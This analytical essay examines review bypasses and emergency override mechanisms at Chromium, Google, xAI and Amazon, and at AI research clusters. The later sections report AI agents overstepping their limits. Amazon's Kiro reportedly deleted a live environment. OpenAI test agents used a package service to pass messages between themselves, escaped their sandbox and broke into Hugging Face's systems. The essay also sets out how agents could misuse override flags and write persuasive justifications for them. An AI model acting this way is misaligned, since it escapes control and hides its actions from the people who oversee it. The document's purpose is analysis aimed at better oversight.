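In *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, Charette (November 2018) objected to the rule for changes that touch many directories. If a developer renamed a function in a basic library, an owner of the library would review the change, but the developer would then have to find the owners of every affected directory, perhaps 50 people, and send each of them a TBR. Charette called this pointless because those owners have practically no say in the name. Instead, he had been putting the library's owner on the TBR line after that owner had approved the change, which was enough to satisfy the ownership check.

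Pranke disliked this because the record would suggest that the change still needed review when it didn't. Chris Hamilton replied that the record was probably already full of such "fake" TBRs. Five days after Charette's proposal, his practice became official policy.

The new policy was reasonable because a qualified person had reviewed the change. But a TBR line could now mean either that a review was pending or that it had already happened, and an auditor could not tell which from the line alone. Pranke mentioned that Google handled such changes internally with a tool for splitting them up and a list of people authorised to approve large-scale changes. Chromium adopted something similar in 2021.

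### No published count

Chromium does not appear to have published how many changes landed through TBR, or how many of them the named reviewers later read. Charette did not think the project had any tools that counted TBRs. Anyone could count the lines that begin with "TBR=" in the public commit history, but the total would include the fake ones and miss any self-approved change without such a line. Later reviews would be harder to count, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a change may leave no record of having read it.

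*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest thing to a count. It studied version 40 of Chrome and another large project, Qt. For each directory, the study measured, among other things, how many changes only the author had approved, and compared this with the defects that users and developers reported after release. Directories with more self-approved changes also had more earlier defects, but the study found no direct link between any measure of review and later defects. Statistical models that left out review fitted the data at least as well.

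This is only weak evidence that skipping review was harmless. Large and busy directories probably have more self-approved changes and more defects regardless of review, which makes the effect of review hard to isolate. Reported defects are also a poor measure of deliberate sabotage, because sabotage is rare and saboteurs try to hide it.

### The block of 24 March 2021

Chromium gave developers several months' notice that it would block changes approved only by their author. *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS* announced that, from the last quarter of 2020, an audit service would automatically file a bug report for every such change that landed, and that the block would follow in early 2021. This order makes sense because the reports could show which teams still depended on self-approval before it stopped working.

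Chromium (2021) also documents a similar auditing program, which regularly fetches new commits, tests each one against a set of rules, and files a bug or sends an email if a commit breaks one. The documentation gives a file of TBR rules as an example, so the project had evidently automated some TBR checks by then. The results would have been the best available measure of the override rate.

On 24 March 2021, Gerrit began to block changes that only their author had approved. It also took over the check for owner approval from a presubmit script, which ran before a change landed and which developers could bypass. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that both measures started together because developers had also used TBR ("to be reviewed") to bypass owners.

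According to Chromium, outside contributors had rarely used the two bypasses, which were "more common" within Google. As Krutauz and colleagues note, paid Google developers write most of Chromium, so they would account for most of the bypasses even if everyone used them at the same rate. The difference therefore does not prove that Google's employees were more careless.

### What replaced TBR

The block would have delayed urgent fixes if every former TBR had gone into the ordinary queue. Chromium asked reviewers to give some useful response within 24 hours, not counting weekends, which is a long time when a bad change has broken the build for everyone. So the project provided other routes for most of these changes.

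| Need | Route after March 2021 | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean revert of a recent change | Rubber Stamper bot | The bot, plus an owner, who may be the author |
| Translations, whitespace and other harmless files | Rubber Stamper bot | The bot, plus an owner, who may be the author |
| Mechanical change across many directories | Owners-Override label | A person authorised to set the label, and a second person's review |
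| Documentation | Ordinary review | Another person, plus an owner, who may be the author |
| Break-glass emergency | Direct push | None before landing, but only several people can do it |

Rubber Stamper is a program that a developer adds to a change the way they would add a human reviewer. According to Chromium's *Rubber-Stamper* (2025), it responds in about one minute, either approving the change or leaving a comment that explains which condition the change failed. If the developer then uploads a new version, the program has to check it again.

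The bot approves changes to files that its configuration lists as harmless. It also approves a revert if Gerrit confirms that it only undoes an earlier change, it falls within a time limit (seven days by default), and none of the affected files is on a list of files that always need human review. Similar conditions apply to a cherry-pick, which copies an existing change to another branch, such as the one for the next release. Anyone who wants to add a pattern of harmless files has to send the configuration change to the security team on call.

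Just before the launch, Chromium let the bot approve copying a change to another branch only within seven days of the original change. It later extended the limit to 14 days. Automatic approval can expand much as TBR did, but someone must change a written setting, and the new limit applies to everyone.

The bot never gives an owner's approval. If it did, anyone able to create a revert could land one without involving another person. Chromium gives the example of someone silently undoing a security fix. Such a revert can restore the old code exactly and still be an attack. The bot can verify the exact match, but it can't judge whether the old code should be restored.

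*Add Bot-Commit, Owners-Override label* (Yang, 2020), a Chromium code change of 1 December 2020, gave the bot both its own approval label and the label that overrides ownership. Two weeks later, *Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole* (Yang, 2020) took the second label away. The commit message does not describe the hole, but it was probably the danger of a silent revert. The same two colleagues reviewed both changes and did not catch the problem in their ordinary review of the first.

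An owner can apparently still use the bot to revert a recent fix in their own directory without another human's approval, unless the file is on the list of files that always need it. Chromium accepted that risk to allow fast repairs. Kempin (2021), in *Add config option to exempt pure reverts from code owner approvals*, added a looser option to Gerrit for projects that want urgent reverts to skip owner approval altogether. Combining that option with a bot like Rubber Stamper would recreate the problem Chromium was trying to avoid.

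Some reverts no longer needed a developer to ask for approval. In April 2021, *Add Bot-Commit +1 to Findit's revert CL* (Nguyen, 2021) gave the bot approval label to reverts created by Findit, another of Chromium's automatic tools. Nguyen noted that he had found no way to test the change and that perhaps it could only be tested in live use.

For large mechanical changes, Chromium created the Owners-Override label, which replaces the approvals of individual directory owners. A developer planning a big refactoring applies for it through a process for large-scale changes, and a second human still has to review the refactoring. For a single smaller change, the owners of certain widely used interfaces can set the label if the edits are mechanical, and members of a senior review group can set it in other cases. This meets Charette's need without a fake TBR, and an auditor can see from the label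 what happened.

Chromium also kept a true break-glass override. Gerrit blocks developers from pushing code directly into the repository, but several people can still do so in an emergency, including on behalf of others. So few people have this access that a reviewer could plausibly examine every push, although Chromium does not say whether anyone does.

Documentation changes got no fast route, except for those the bot can approve as harmless. Senior leaders decided by majority that better documentation was worth the delay. This was a real loss for developers who had used TBR for documentation, but it was a legitimate choice, because the project had no reason to build a replacement once it decided that the need did not justify an exception.

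### Pressure on the new routes

After the block, developers could still land unreviewed code by getting a change approved and then adding files to it, because the old approval stayed attached. On 20 January 2022, after reports of problematic changes landing without review, Clinton (2022) announced in *PSA* that approvals in the main repository would lapse whenever the list of files changed. He withdrew the measure four days later because it had slowed people down too much, and reinstated it in August with clearer explanations in Gerrit.

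The complaints resumed at once. Avi Drissman, who did about 2,000 reviews a year, said his queue had roughly doubled. Half the changes he opened were ones he had already approved, and unless the author pointed out something new, he simply approved them again. Kasting had begun to resist adding tests because a new test file would cancel his approvals. Daniel Cheng described a change that had lost three approvals because of one small correction and would probably land through Owners-Override instead.

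These are individual accounts from annoyed people, and Clinton's thread contains no figures for the whole project. They are still plausible, and are what one would expect when the ordinary route gets slower while an override remains available. The extra reviews did not completely close the gap. Matthew Menke pointed out that a malicious developer could get approval for a typo correction and then put bad code in the same file.

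Clinton refused requests to exempt test files. In October 2022 his colleague Julie Parent said that the measure was meant to comply with Google policy and could not be reversed, but that her team was seeking permission to keep owners' approvals valid for unchanged files.

Chromium has also worked on its ordinary review process. Under the current version of Chromium's *Code Reviews*, a co-owner can start removing, with four weeks' notice, an owner who has failed to meet the project's expectations for more than a quarter. Those expectations had long included having time for reviews, so the procedure offers a remedy for the kind of delay Mazzoni complained about in 2013.

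In October 2024, Grieve (2024) announced in *PSA* that Chromium would by default stop asking for an owner's approval when one directory adds another to the list of code it may use. He said the approval was usually "just a rubber stamp review". Directories that still want the review can opt in. Developers now have one less reason to look for a way round the owners, but fewer owners will notice who has started to depend on their code.

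## Running unreviewed code in an emergency at Google

Binary Authorization for Borg is the admission check that controls which code can run on Google's own clusters, whereas Chromium's rules govern its repository. Borg is the system that starts and manages jobs on those clusters. The check has an emergency flag that lets an engineer run an unreviewed program built outside the trusted build system.

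Google describes the flag as a last resort for outages and for failures of the check itself.

### What happens after an engineer sets the flag

If a service fails and the engineer on call has a fix that no colleague has reviewed, the engineer can resubmit the job with the flag, which turns off the code check. Google does not say whether the flag also relaxes the rule on who may start the job. Normally, only the employees responsible for a service can start jobs under its identity, which determines what data those jobs can reach. If that rule still holds in an emergency, an engineer on the maps team can't use the flag to run a program that reads stored email.

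The engineer has to include a justification in the request. This requirement probably stops few people, judging by the warfarin alert that clinicians had to answer, but a reviewer can check the justification. If the engineer names an outage, for example, the reviewer can look up whether it happened.

The check then logs the job's details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. An investigator can trace an ordinary job back to its source code through its provenance, but an emergency job may have none. Without the snapshot, the job's author could delete the only copy of the source. In the earlier 2 a.m. example, the snapshot would contain the line that copies the model to an outside address. By default, Google keeps source code for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never submitted it to the repository, but it does not say whether this applies to emergency snapshots.

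The code alone may not show whether a job is safe, because an ordinary file-copying program becomes dangerous if someone starts it with the wrong destination. Google normally requires review of such settings too, so an override can let through an unreviewed setting as well as an unreviewed program. Spradlin and colleagues advise logging enough information to repeat the whole policy check later. On Borg, Google's engineers had to combine three logs to do this, because a job request refers to its software packages and reserved machine capacity without describing them.

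The system also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The owners are best placed to know whether there was an emergency, and they may notice if a colleague's account was used without the colleague's knowledge. But they also want their service running, and may have asked for the override themselves. The security team has less at stake and can see if one service uses the flag regularly. Google does not say how soon anyone must read these notices, or whether anyone must decide if the override was justified.

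At least once a day, another process checks jobs against their current policies, including jobs that engineers started with the flag. If a job does not comply, the process notifies the service's owners. This is meant to catch forgotten emergency jobs, which could otherwise keep running unreviewed code with access to user data for months after the outage ends.

A daily check is too slow to stop theft, since a program may need only minutes to copy a file, so Google has to rely on the notice sent at the start for that. Google also does not say that the daily check stops any jobs, so a job can apparently keep running if its owners ignore the notices. One reason to let it run is that stopping it automatically could take down the service the engineer had just repaired. But Google mentions sending the daily notices only to the owners, and repeated notices would be more useful if they also went to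 someone outside the team.

### Lasting exemptions and machine-learning code

Google also lets some services avoid the check without the emergency flag.

| Route at Google | Before the job starts | Daily check |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency flag | The engineer gives a justification | Notifies the owners if the job violates the policy |
| Opt-out from blocking | The service needs an adequate justification | Still applies |
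| Looser policy | Someone reviews the change of policy | Applies the looser policy, unless the policy turns the check off |
| "Alternative controls" for some code | Not described | Not described |

The opt-out is the milder exemption because the owners still learn about jobs that break the rules. If the policy is loosened instead, the same job may comply, and the daily check won't report it. Google treats a policy as code, so changing one requires a second person, but an engineer can use the emergency flag without one. This division is sensible because a policy change lasts longer than an emergency job should.

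The alternative controls apply to high-frequency data analysis as well as machine-learning code. Google says they compensate for the missing human review but does not explain how. They might restrict the data a job can read or where it can send its output, but this is a guess. An AI developer can therefore copy the emergency procedure from Google's description, but not the arrangement for everyday experiments, which the developer probably needs more.

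### How rare is rare enough

Google does not appear to have published an override rate. The most recent detailed account, Lees and Chuvakin (2025) in *How Google Does It*, says that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week but does not mention the emergency flag.

Even with a very low override rate, a company can have more overrides than it can review. At four billion containers a week, one override per million containers would mean 4,000 overrides a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 670 hours, or the full-time work of 17 people. The real workload could be much smaller, because one job may start thousands of containers and needs only one review.

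A company introducing a check can estimate the demand for overrides with a dry run, in which the check admits every job and records which ones it would have refused. According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google started this way, but its operations staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now monitors only briefly before it starts blocking. Lees and Chuvakin still advise newcomers to begin with a dry run. On a research cluster, the number of would-be refusals gives a rough ceiling on overrides, and the reasons for them show which jobs need a better way to run without an override.

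### Refusals that nobody could explain

Faults in the checking system caused some refusals at Google. Spradlin and colleagues describe an early design in which the build system uploaded provenance to a database and the check looked it up by the program's hash. The same file could have many records, and the empty file had millions because many builds produce one. If none of the records passed, the check could only report something like "None of these 497,129 records met the policy." Some uploads also failed silently, and the check then refused the program without its author knowing why.

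They recommend sending the provenance along with the program, applying only one policy to each deployment, and writing error messages that explain how to fix the problem. This should also reduce overrides, though they do not present it as a way to do so. An engineer who is refused during an outage without a clear explanation has good reason to set the flag. A company that finds many such cases in its log should fix the check before it restricts the engineers.

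Their book also asks companies to review settings as strictly as code, to allow a manual override in emergencies, and to log and audit its use. Engineers may need more persuading to accept this than to accept the rule for code. Spradlin and colleagues note that engineers who would never build a live program from an unreviewed local copy may change a setting without hesitation.

### The version Google sells

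Google Cloud sells a similar check to customers who use Kubernetes. According to its *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the customer overrides the check by adding a label with the value "true" to the specification of a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts. Kubernetes then admits the image even if the policy would block it. The example has no field for recording why the customer overrode the check.

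On Cloud Run, a service for running containers without managing a cluster, Google Cloud does ask for a typed justification for an override. When the check blocks an image, a "Breakglass" button appears with the error message. The button is handy in an outage, but it also offers the override to people who have not yet tried to find out why the image was blocked.

Both versions log the override even if the image complied with the policy. The log can therefore overstate how often people ran forbidden images, but it also shows unnecessary overrides.

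The customer has to look for these entries. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* provides separate searches for overrides, blocked images, dry runs and cases in which the check failed open. The search for overrides covers requests to create or update pods, so one engineer's decision may produce hundreds of entries. If the checking service is unavailable, the customer's cluster admits the image, so a customer with no overrides in the log may still have let in unchecked images during an outage. Google's internal flag, by contrast, is partly a backup for failures that would block a job.

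Customers can get something like Google's daily check, but they have to switch it on and write a second policy that matches the first. Otherwise, the system logs an override only once. The check examines running pods at least every 24 hours and logs those that violate the second policy, according to Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview*, but it does not stop them. Customers also have to keep the two policies matched, because if they tighten only the first, the daily log will miss violations of the new rule.

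Google's paid security service has a ready-made alert for overrides, which Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* classifies as possible attempts by an attacker to avoid security controls. The alert names the account and the pod, and the instructions for responders include checking what else the account did. That is good advice, because an attacker who has taken over an account will rarely stop after starting one job. The instructions also include identifying a "certificate signing request", which makes little sense here and probably comes from the text for another alert.

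A second Google Cloud alert covers updates to workloads that carry the override label. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection*, both alerts were still previews as of August 2026 and had a low severity rating by default, while any action by a service account that has been inactive for more than 180 days gets a high rating. Spradlin and colleagues want every override to raise an alarm. A low rating is understandable if most overrides are honest, but a security team that filters out low-severity alerts will never see these two.

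Red Hat has a comparable check called StackRox. Overriding it triggers a separate policy violation that includes details of the deployment, according to Red Hat's *Bypassing StackRox Admission Controller Enforcement in the CI/CD Pipeline*. Red Hat also recommends including a link to a ticket or a reference to an approved change. A reviewer can check these more easily than a typed explanation, because other people have usually worked on the same ticket.

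### A flag left in a shared template

A Cloud Run customer can also write the override and its justification directly into a service's configuration file. Google Cloud warns that this can make all later deployments bypass the check with the same justification, but it does not report any cases of this happening. The example below is a hypothetical application of the warning to a research cluster.

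Suppose twelve researchers start their training jobs from a shared template on a Kubernetes cluster. At 2 a.m., one of them adds the override label to the template to restart a crashed run. In the morning, a colleague reviews the fix and the trusted system builds a proper image, but nobody removes the label.

From then on, the cluster admits every job from that template, whatever image it contains. If a researcher substitutes an image built on a laptop, the job starts like any other. The researchers get no error messages, and most don't know they are using an override. This goes further than normalization of deviance, because most of them would not notice the departure from the rule.

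Suppose the cluster starts 3,000 jobs a week and 15 of them, or 0.5 percent, normally use an override. If another 300 use one because of the template, the total rises to 315, or 10.5 percent. Anyone watching the rate would notice, but if nobody does for a few months, the auditors may take the higher rate for normal, or hide the template's entries because they all look alike. An intruder could then start a job from the same template and escape review.

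The customer's daily check would not solve this, because it logs images that violate the policy and the new image complies. The daily entries would stop while the label remained. The customer could find the problem by comparing the two logs. Many overrides without matching violations suggest that people are bypassing a check their jobs would pass.

Google Cloud tells users to remove the label when they have finished, but an engineer can easily forget. An older form of the label still works, so anyone searching the templates for leftover labels has to look for both forms.

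Treating settings as code, as advised, would largely prevent the problem. If every change to the shared template needed a colleague's approval, the engineer at 2 a.m. could add the label only to a private copy. The emergency job would still start, and the other researchers would use the unchanged template the next morning.

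## Skipped review at xAI and Amazon

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation, so one new sentence can change the answers all users get. Spradlin and colleagues want companies to review settings of this kind as strictly as code. In February and May 2025, unapproved changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reached the public. In December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon reportedly disrupted a cloud service while making changes that no second person had approved. On the published evidence, none of these was a break-glass override, because nobody declared an emergency.

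### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, an X user posted screenshots of instructions for the chatbot Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to VentureBeat. Latin Times reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and engineering lead, replied that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that Musk was not involved.

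eWeek reports that xAI reverted the change immediately after learning of it. That dates the end of the change but not its start, so its exact duration is unclear, although Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, calls the block brief.

Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If they read it before it took effect and let it through, the ordinary review failed. If they could only have noticed it afterwards, the employee's permissions were too broad, because they allowed the employee to change the live instructions alone. The employee did not need an override in either case.

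The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement that Gizmodo quotes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that for several hours that day, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said the change violated its policies and admitted that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

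This time xAI clearly had a review rule, and somebody bypassed it, probably easily. The company called the change unauthorised, so it can't have gone through an approved emergency route. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI was adding safeguards to stop employees updating Grok without a review, which implies that at least one of them could do so until then. xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved.

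Users of X noticed both changes before xAI explained them. In February they could read the instruction because xAI deliberately left its prompts visible. In May the answers were odd enough that users noticed the change without seeing the prompt. A subtler change to a hidden prompt could have lasted much longer.

### Which promises xAI kept

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, make its code review more rigorous, and monitor Grok around the clock, according to Gonzales. The Decoder (2025) confirmed soon afterwards that the prompts were on GitHub. Outsiders can't readily check the other two promises, which concern internal procedures.

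Publishing the prompts helps outsiders find bad instructions that xAI's own reviewers have approved. It is much less useful against an unreviewed change to the live prompt, like the one in May, because the person making the change doesn't have to update the public copy. To catch such a change, xAI would have to compare the live prompt with the reviewed one automatically, much as Google's daily check compares running jobs with their policies.

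Round-the-clock monitoring makes sense for a change made at 3:15 a.m., when few colleagues are likely to be at work. But if the monitors watch only Grok's answers, they can't react until the answers have gone wrong, whereas an alarm triggered by the edit itself would come earlier.

### The Kiro disruption

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent, which can make a series of changes on its own. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had let Kiro change a system in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also quoted a senior AWS employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention.

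Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls" in the role, or set of permissions, being used. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon also said that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon did not confirm or deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

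The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gives them the same permissions, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. The Stack quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". If both are right, the agent could make the change because the engineer's role allowed it. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call this an AI error.

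The employees also said that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have. Amazon did not address this directly in its reply, but it listed "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems) among the safeguards added after the incident. Perhaps a second approval had been customary but the system did not enforce it, or the requirement depended on the role. Either would explain why employees called it normal and Amazon later made it mandatory.

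By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But the engineer who gave it the task can approve or refuse the request without involving a second person.

The event therefore seems to be a case of an overly broad permission. If AWS kept an override log for this system, it probably had no entry for the event, because the role already permitted the action.

### Amazon's approval rules in 2026

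As The Stack notes, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under the new AWS rule or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and the engineer then hands it to an agent, the agent's actions may go unreviewed.

Amazon's retail business introduced separate rules after its website failed repeatedly in early March. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* describes the failures, drawing on a Business Insider report about internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, partly because of Amazon's AI assistant Q, and the company lost 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it lost 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone deployed a change to the live system without using the formal documentation and approval process.

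The 5 March outage is a clearer case of skipped review than the Kiro disruption, because a formal process existed and somebody did not use it. The reported facts don't establish whether the deployment system would have accepted any change without approval or the person found a way around it, and the remedy depends on which was the case.

Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, responded with 90 days of what he called "controlled friction" for about 335 of the most important retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. If the 90 days started with the 10 March staff meeting, they ended in early June. Treadwell said Amazon would also invest in more durable safeguards.

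According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported a stricter rule at Amazon, under which junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and Fortune (2026) also reports its denial. The denial is compatible with Treadwell's 90-day measures, because they covered particular systems and apparently applied whether or not an engineer had used AI.

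Amazon also said that only one of the recent retail incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an early version of the document for the staff meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing fact.

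### What an override log would have added

xAI could date the May change to within minutes, so it evidently had some record of it. Amazon presumably had a record of Kiro's commands too. But in an ordinary activity log, a harmful change can look like thousands of permitted ones. A logged override marks the action as exceptional when it happens, gives the user's reason and alerts somebody whose job is to examine it.

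At xAI, an alert at 3:15 a.m. might have cut several hours of strange answers to a few minutes, if anyone was on duty to read it. In February, the company explained the change after the criticism had begun. Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. If the employee had typed a reason before making the change, it would be better evidence of that motive, particularly since, as Platformer notes, people had long wondered whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with Grok's answers. The entry could not prove that nobody had ordered the change, but an auditor would know whom to ask.

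The same record would have clarified the Kiro case. If AWS had required a declared override to delete a live environment, the log would have recorded whether the engineer or the agent declared it, and whether the engineer had seen the planned deletion. Amazon could then have checked its claim of user error against the log.

A log would also include the harmless cases. The four changes became known because they had visible effects, and neither company appears to have published how often people skipped review without consequences. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether Amazon's change of 5 March was one engineer's carelessness or one of hundreds that month that skipped the approval process, unusual only because it broke something.

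None of this would have helped if people could still bypass review without leaving a record. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May would have had little reason to declare an override when they could simply skip the review. A company can trust its override log only after it has blocked such bypasses, or can at least detect them.

### When an agent holds the right to override

An agent that has all of an engineer's permissions may also be able to set the emergency flag. On Google Cloud's Kubernetes service, for example, a program can add the override label as easily as a person can.

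The most obvious change is in the number of overrides. Suppose 100 engineers each use an override twice a year, or about four a week between them. At ten minutes each, these take 40 minutes a week to review. Now suppose each engineer has an agent that starts 50 jobs a day and uses the override for 0.5 percent of them. The agents alone produce 175 overrides a week, which take 29 hours to review. The override rate still looks low because the agents have also increased the number of jobs.

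Agents also work fast. An engineer blocked by the cluster at 2 a.m. has to read the error message, find the flag and decide to use it, and may wake a colleague instead. An agent can retry with the flag within seconds, and if told to get the job running, it may treat the flag as one more option to try. It can then repeat this on hundreds of machines before anyone opens the first alert.

The typed reason for an override loses most of its already small value when an agent writes it. Norwegian hospital staff could enter a single character, which at least showed a reviewer that they had made no effort. An agent can write a fluent paragraph that names the affected service and the urgency without taking any of an engineer's time, and the engineer may never have read it. An agent could also mislead a reviewer without intending to deceive. If it relied on the kind of outdated wiki page behind Amazon's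 retail incident, it could justify an override in detail with instructions that no longer apply.

Reviewers would therefore need evidence other than the agent's own account, such as the task the engineer gave it, the commands it ran and an incident report from somebody else. They would also need to know that an agent was involved. If it works under the engineer's role, the log may show only the engineer's name, the reverse of the problem with SAP's shared firefighter accounts.

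A manager can talk to an engineer who uses overrides for convenience, but when an agent does the same, the company has to change the agent's instructions or permissions, or talk to whoever gave it the task. That person may not be checking the agent's work closely. In a survey of 1,100 developers that TechTarget cites, 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-scanning tool, so it benefits from such results.

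Pressure to produce more can make this worse. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 memo in which senior engineers tell Amazon's engineers that the company has sometimes measured teams by their use of AI tools or their numbers of code changes and reviews. The senior engineers write that these measures correlate well with useful results, but they call them "deeply flawed" and warn against turning them into targets. A reviewer whose team must complete more reviews has a reason to approve each change quickly, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

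Amazon's argument that a person could have caused the same disruption is still partly right. The role was too broad for a human as well. The company also said there was no evidence that errors are more common with AI tools, and one incident can't show that they are. But waiting for a reviewer can keep an engineer up at night, which isn't a problem for an agent, so denying the override to an agent does less harm. In an outage, an engineer can still declare the emergency personally and let the agent prepare the fix.

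## Exceptions and alerts in AI research clusters

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its research cluster escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No engineer had used an override to let them out, but two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents' activity and the staff on call had let the test continue.

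### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI describes the events in a technical report from August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they later used it to get out of the sandbox.

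On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious traffic inside the research network. Responders traced it to the test and found that the agents were using the package service to leave messages for one another and reach further into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The responders had identified the source correctly. OpenAI's account of that day doesn't explain why this seemed sufficient, but the mistake is easy to make during a hacking test. Agents in such a test have to attack something, so an alert about an attack can look like a sign that the test is working. The package service, however, was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and not a target in the exercise.

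| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's account of May mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and the agents' messages | The test continued |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July |
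| 19 July | Staff detected more suspicious activity | On 20 July OpenAI linked it to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The agents had gained administrator control on 26 June, the day before the alert, so a closer look on 27 June might have revealed it eight days sooner.

Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later. On 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the messages and the internet access were available, and it later concluded that training had reinforced their habit of using improvised channels. A pause would have helped most if someone had used it to examine the agents' behaviour as well as the software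 they had broken into.

OpenAI's responders noticed the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it when the company made its repairs in early July. Senior NASA officials were similarly unaware of the launch constraint on the shuttle's seals. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the staff who responded in June knew that similar behaviour had been seen in May. This was normalization of deviance if they knew and were less alarmed as a result, but a communication failure if nobody had told them.

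### Exceptions granted in advance

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to customers' use of its models. This standing exception had a sound reason, since some of those safeguards block dangerous requests and a hacking test with them on would partly measure the safeguards instead of the model.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on its own employees' use of advanced models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The agents in the July tests, which had fewer restrictions than a customer's agent, therefore lacked the closer monitoring that might have made up for this.

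OpenAI could perhaps have kept some of the missing safeguards on. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, it gave its agents the instructions and software that customers get with Codex, its coding agent. This could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that examines risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These findings are modest evidence because OpenAI ran the experiments itself and already knew about the incident, but they suggest that it had exempted the tests from more safeguards than the measurement required.

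The agents were also harder to trace because many research jobs shared one login for the package service, much as accountants share SAP's firefighter accounts. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs when it made its repairs in July.

In August, OpenAI also changed its rules on internet access. Technical controls now had to keep high-risk jobs off the live internet, although some of these jobs could use a service that stores copies of web pages. Other research jobs could fetch live pages through that service only with case-by-case approval from OpenAI.

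Such an approval becomes a standing exception if it outlasts the job that needed it. OpenAI describes the rule without saying who approves requests, when approvals expire or how many jobs have one. The number of approvals divided by the number of research jobs would be the closest measure at OpenAI to an override rate for network access.

In September a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. A complete ban is easier to check than case-by-case permission because any connection is a violation, so nobody has to consult a list of approvals.

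Neither rule removes the risk of a configuration error. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar problem. Its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing after someone accidentally gave them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At both companies, the permissions were too broad, as in Amazon's Kiro disruption, and a log of approved exceptions would have missed them.

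### Who decides that an alarm is false

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitoring system that lets users dismiss alarms that interrupt their own work. The monitor follows each full session of an internal model that works on its own for long periods. If the model appears to be bypassing the user's instructions or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

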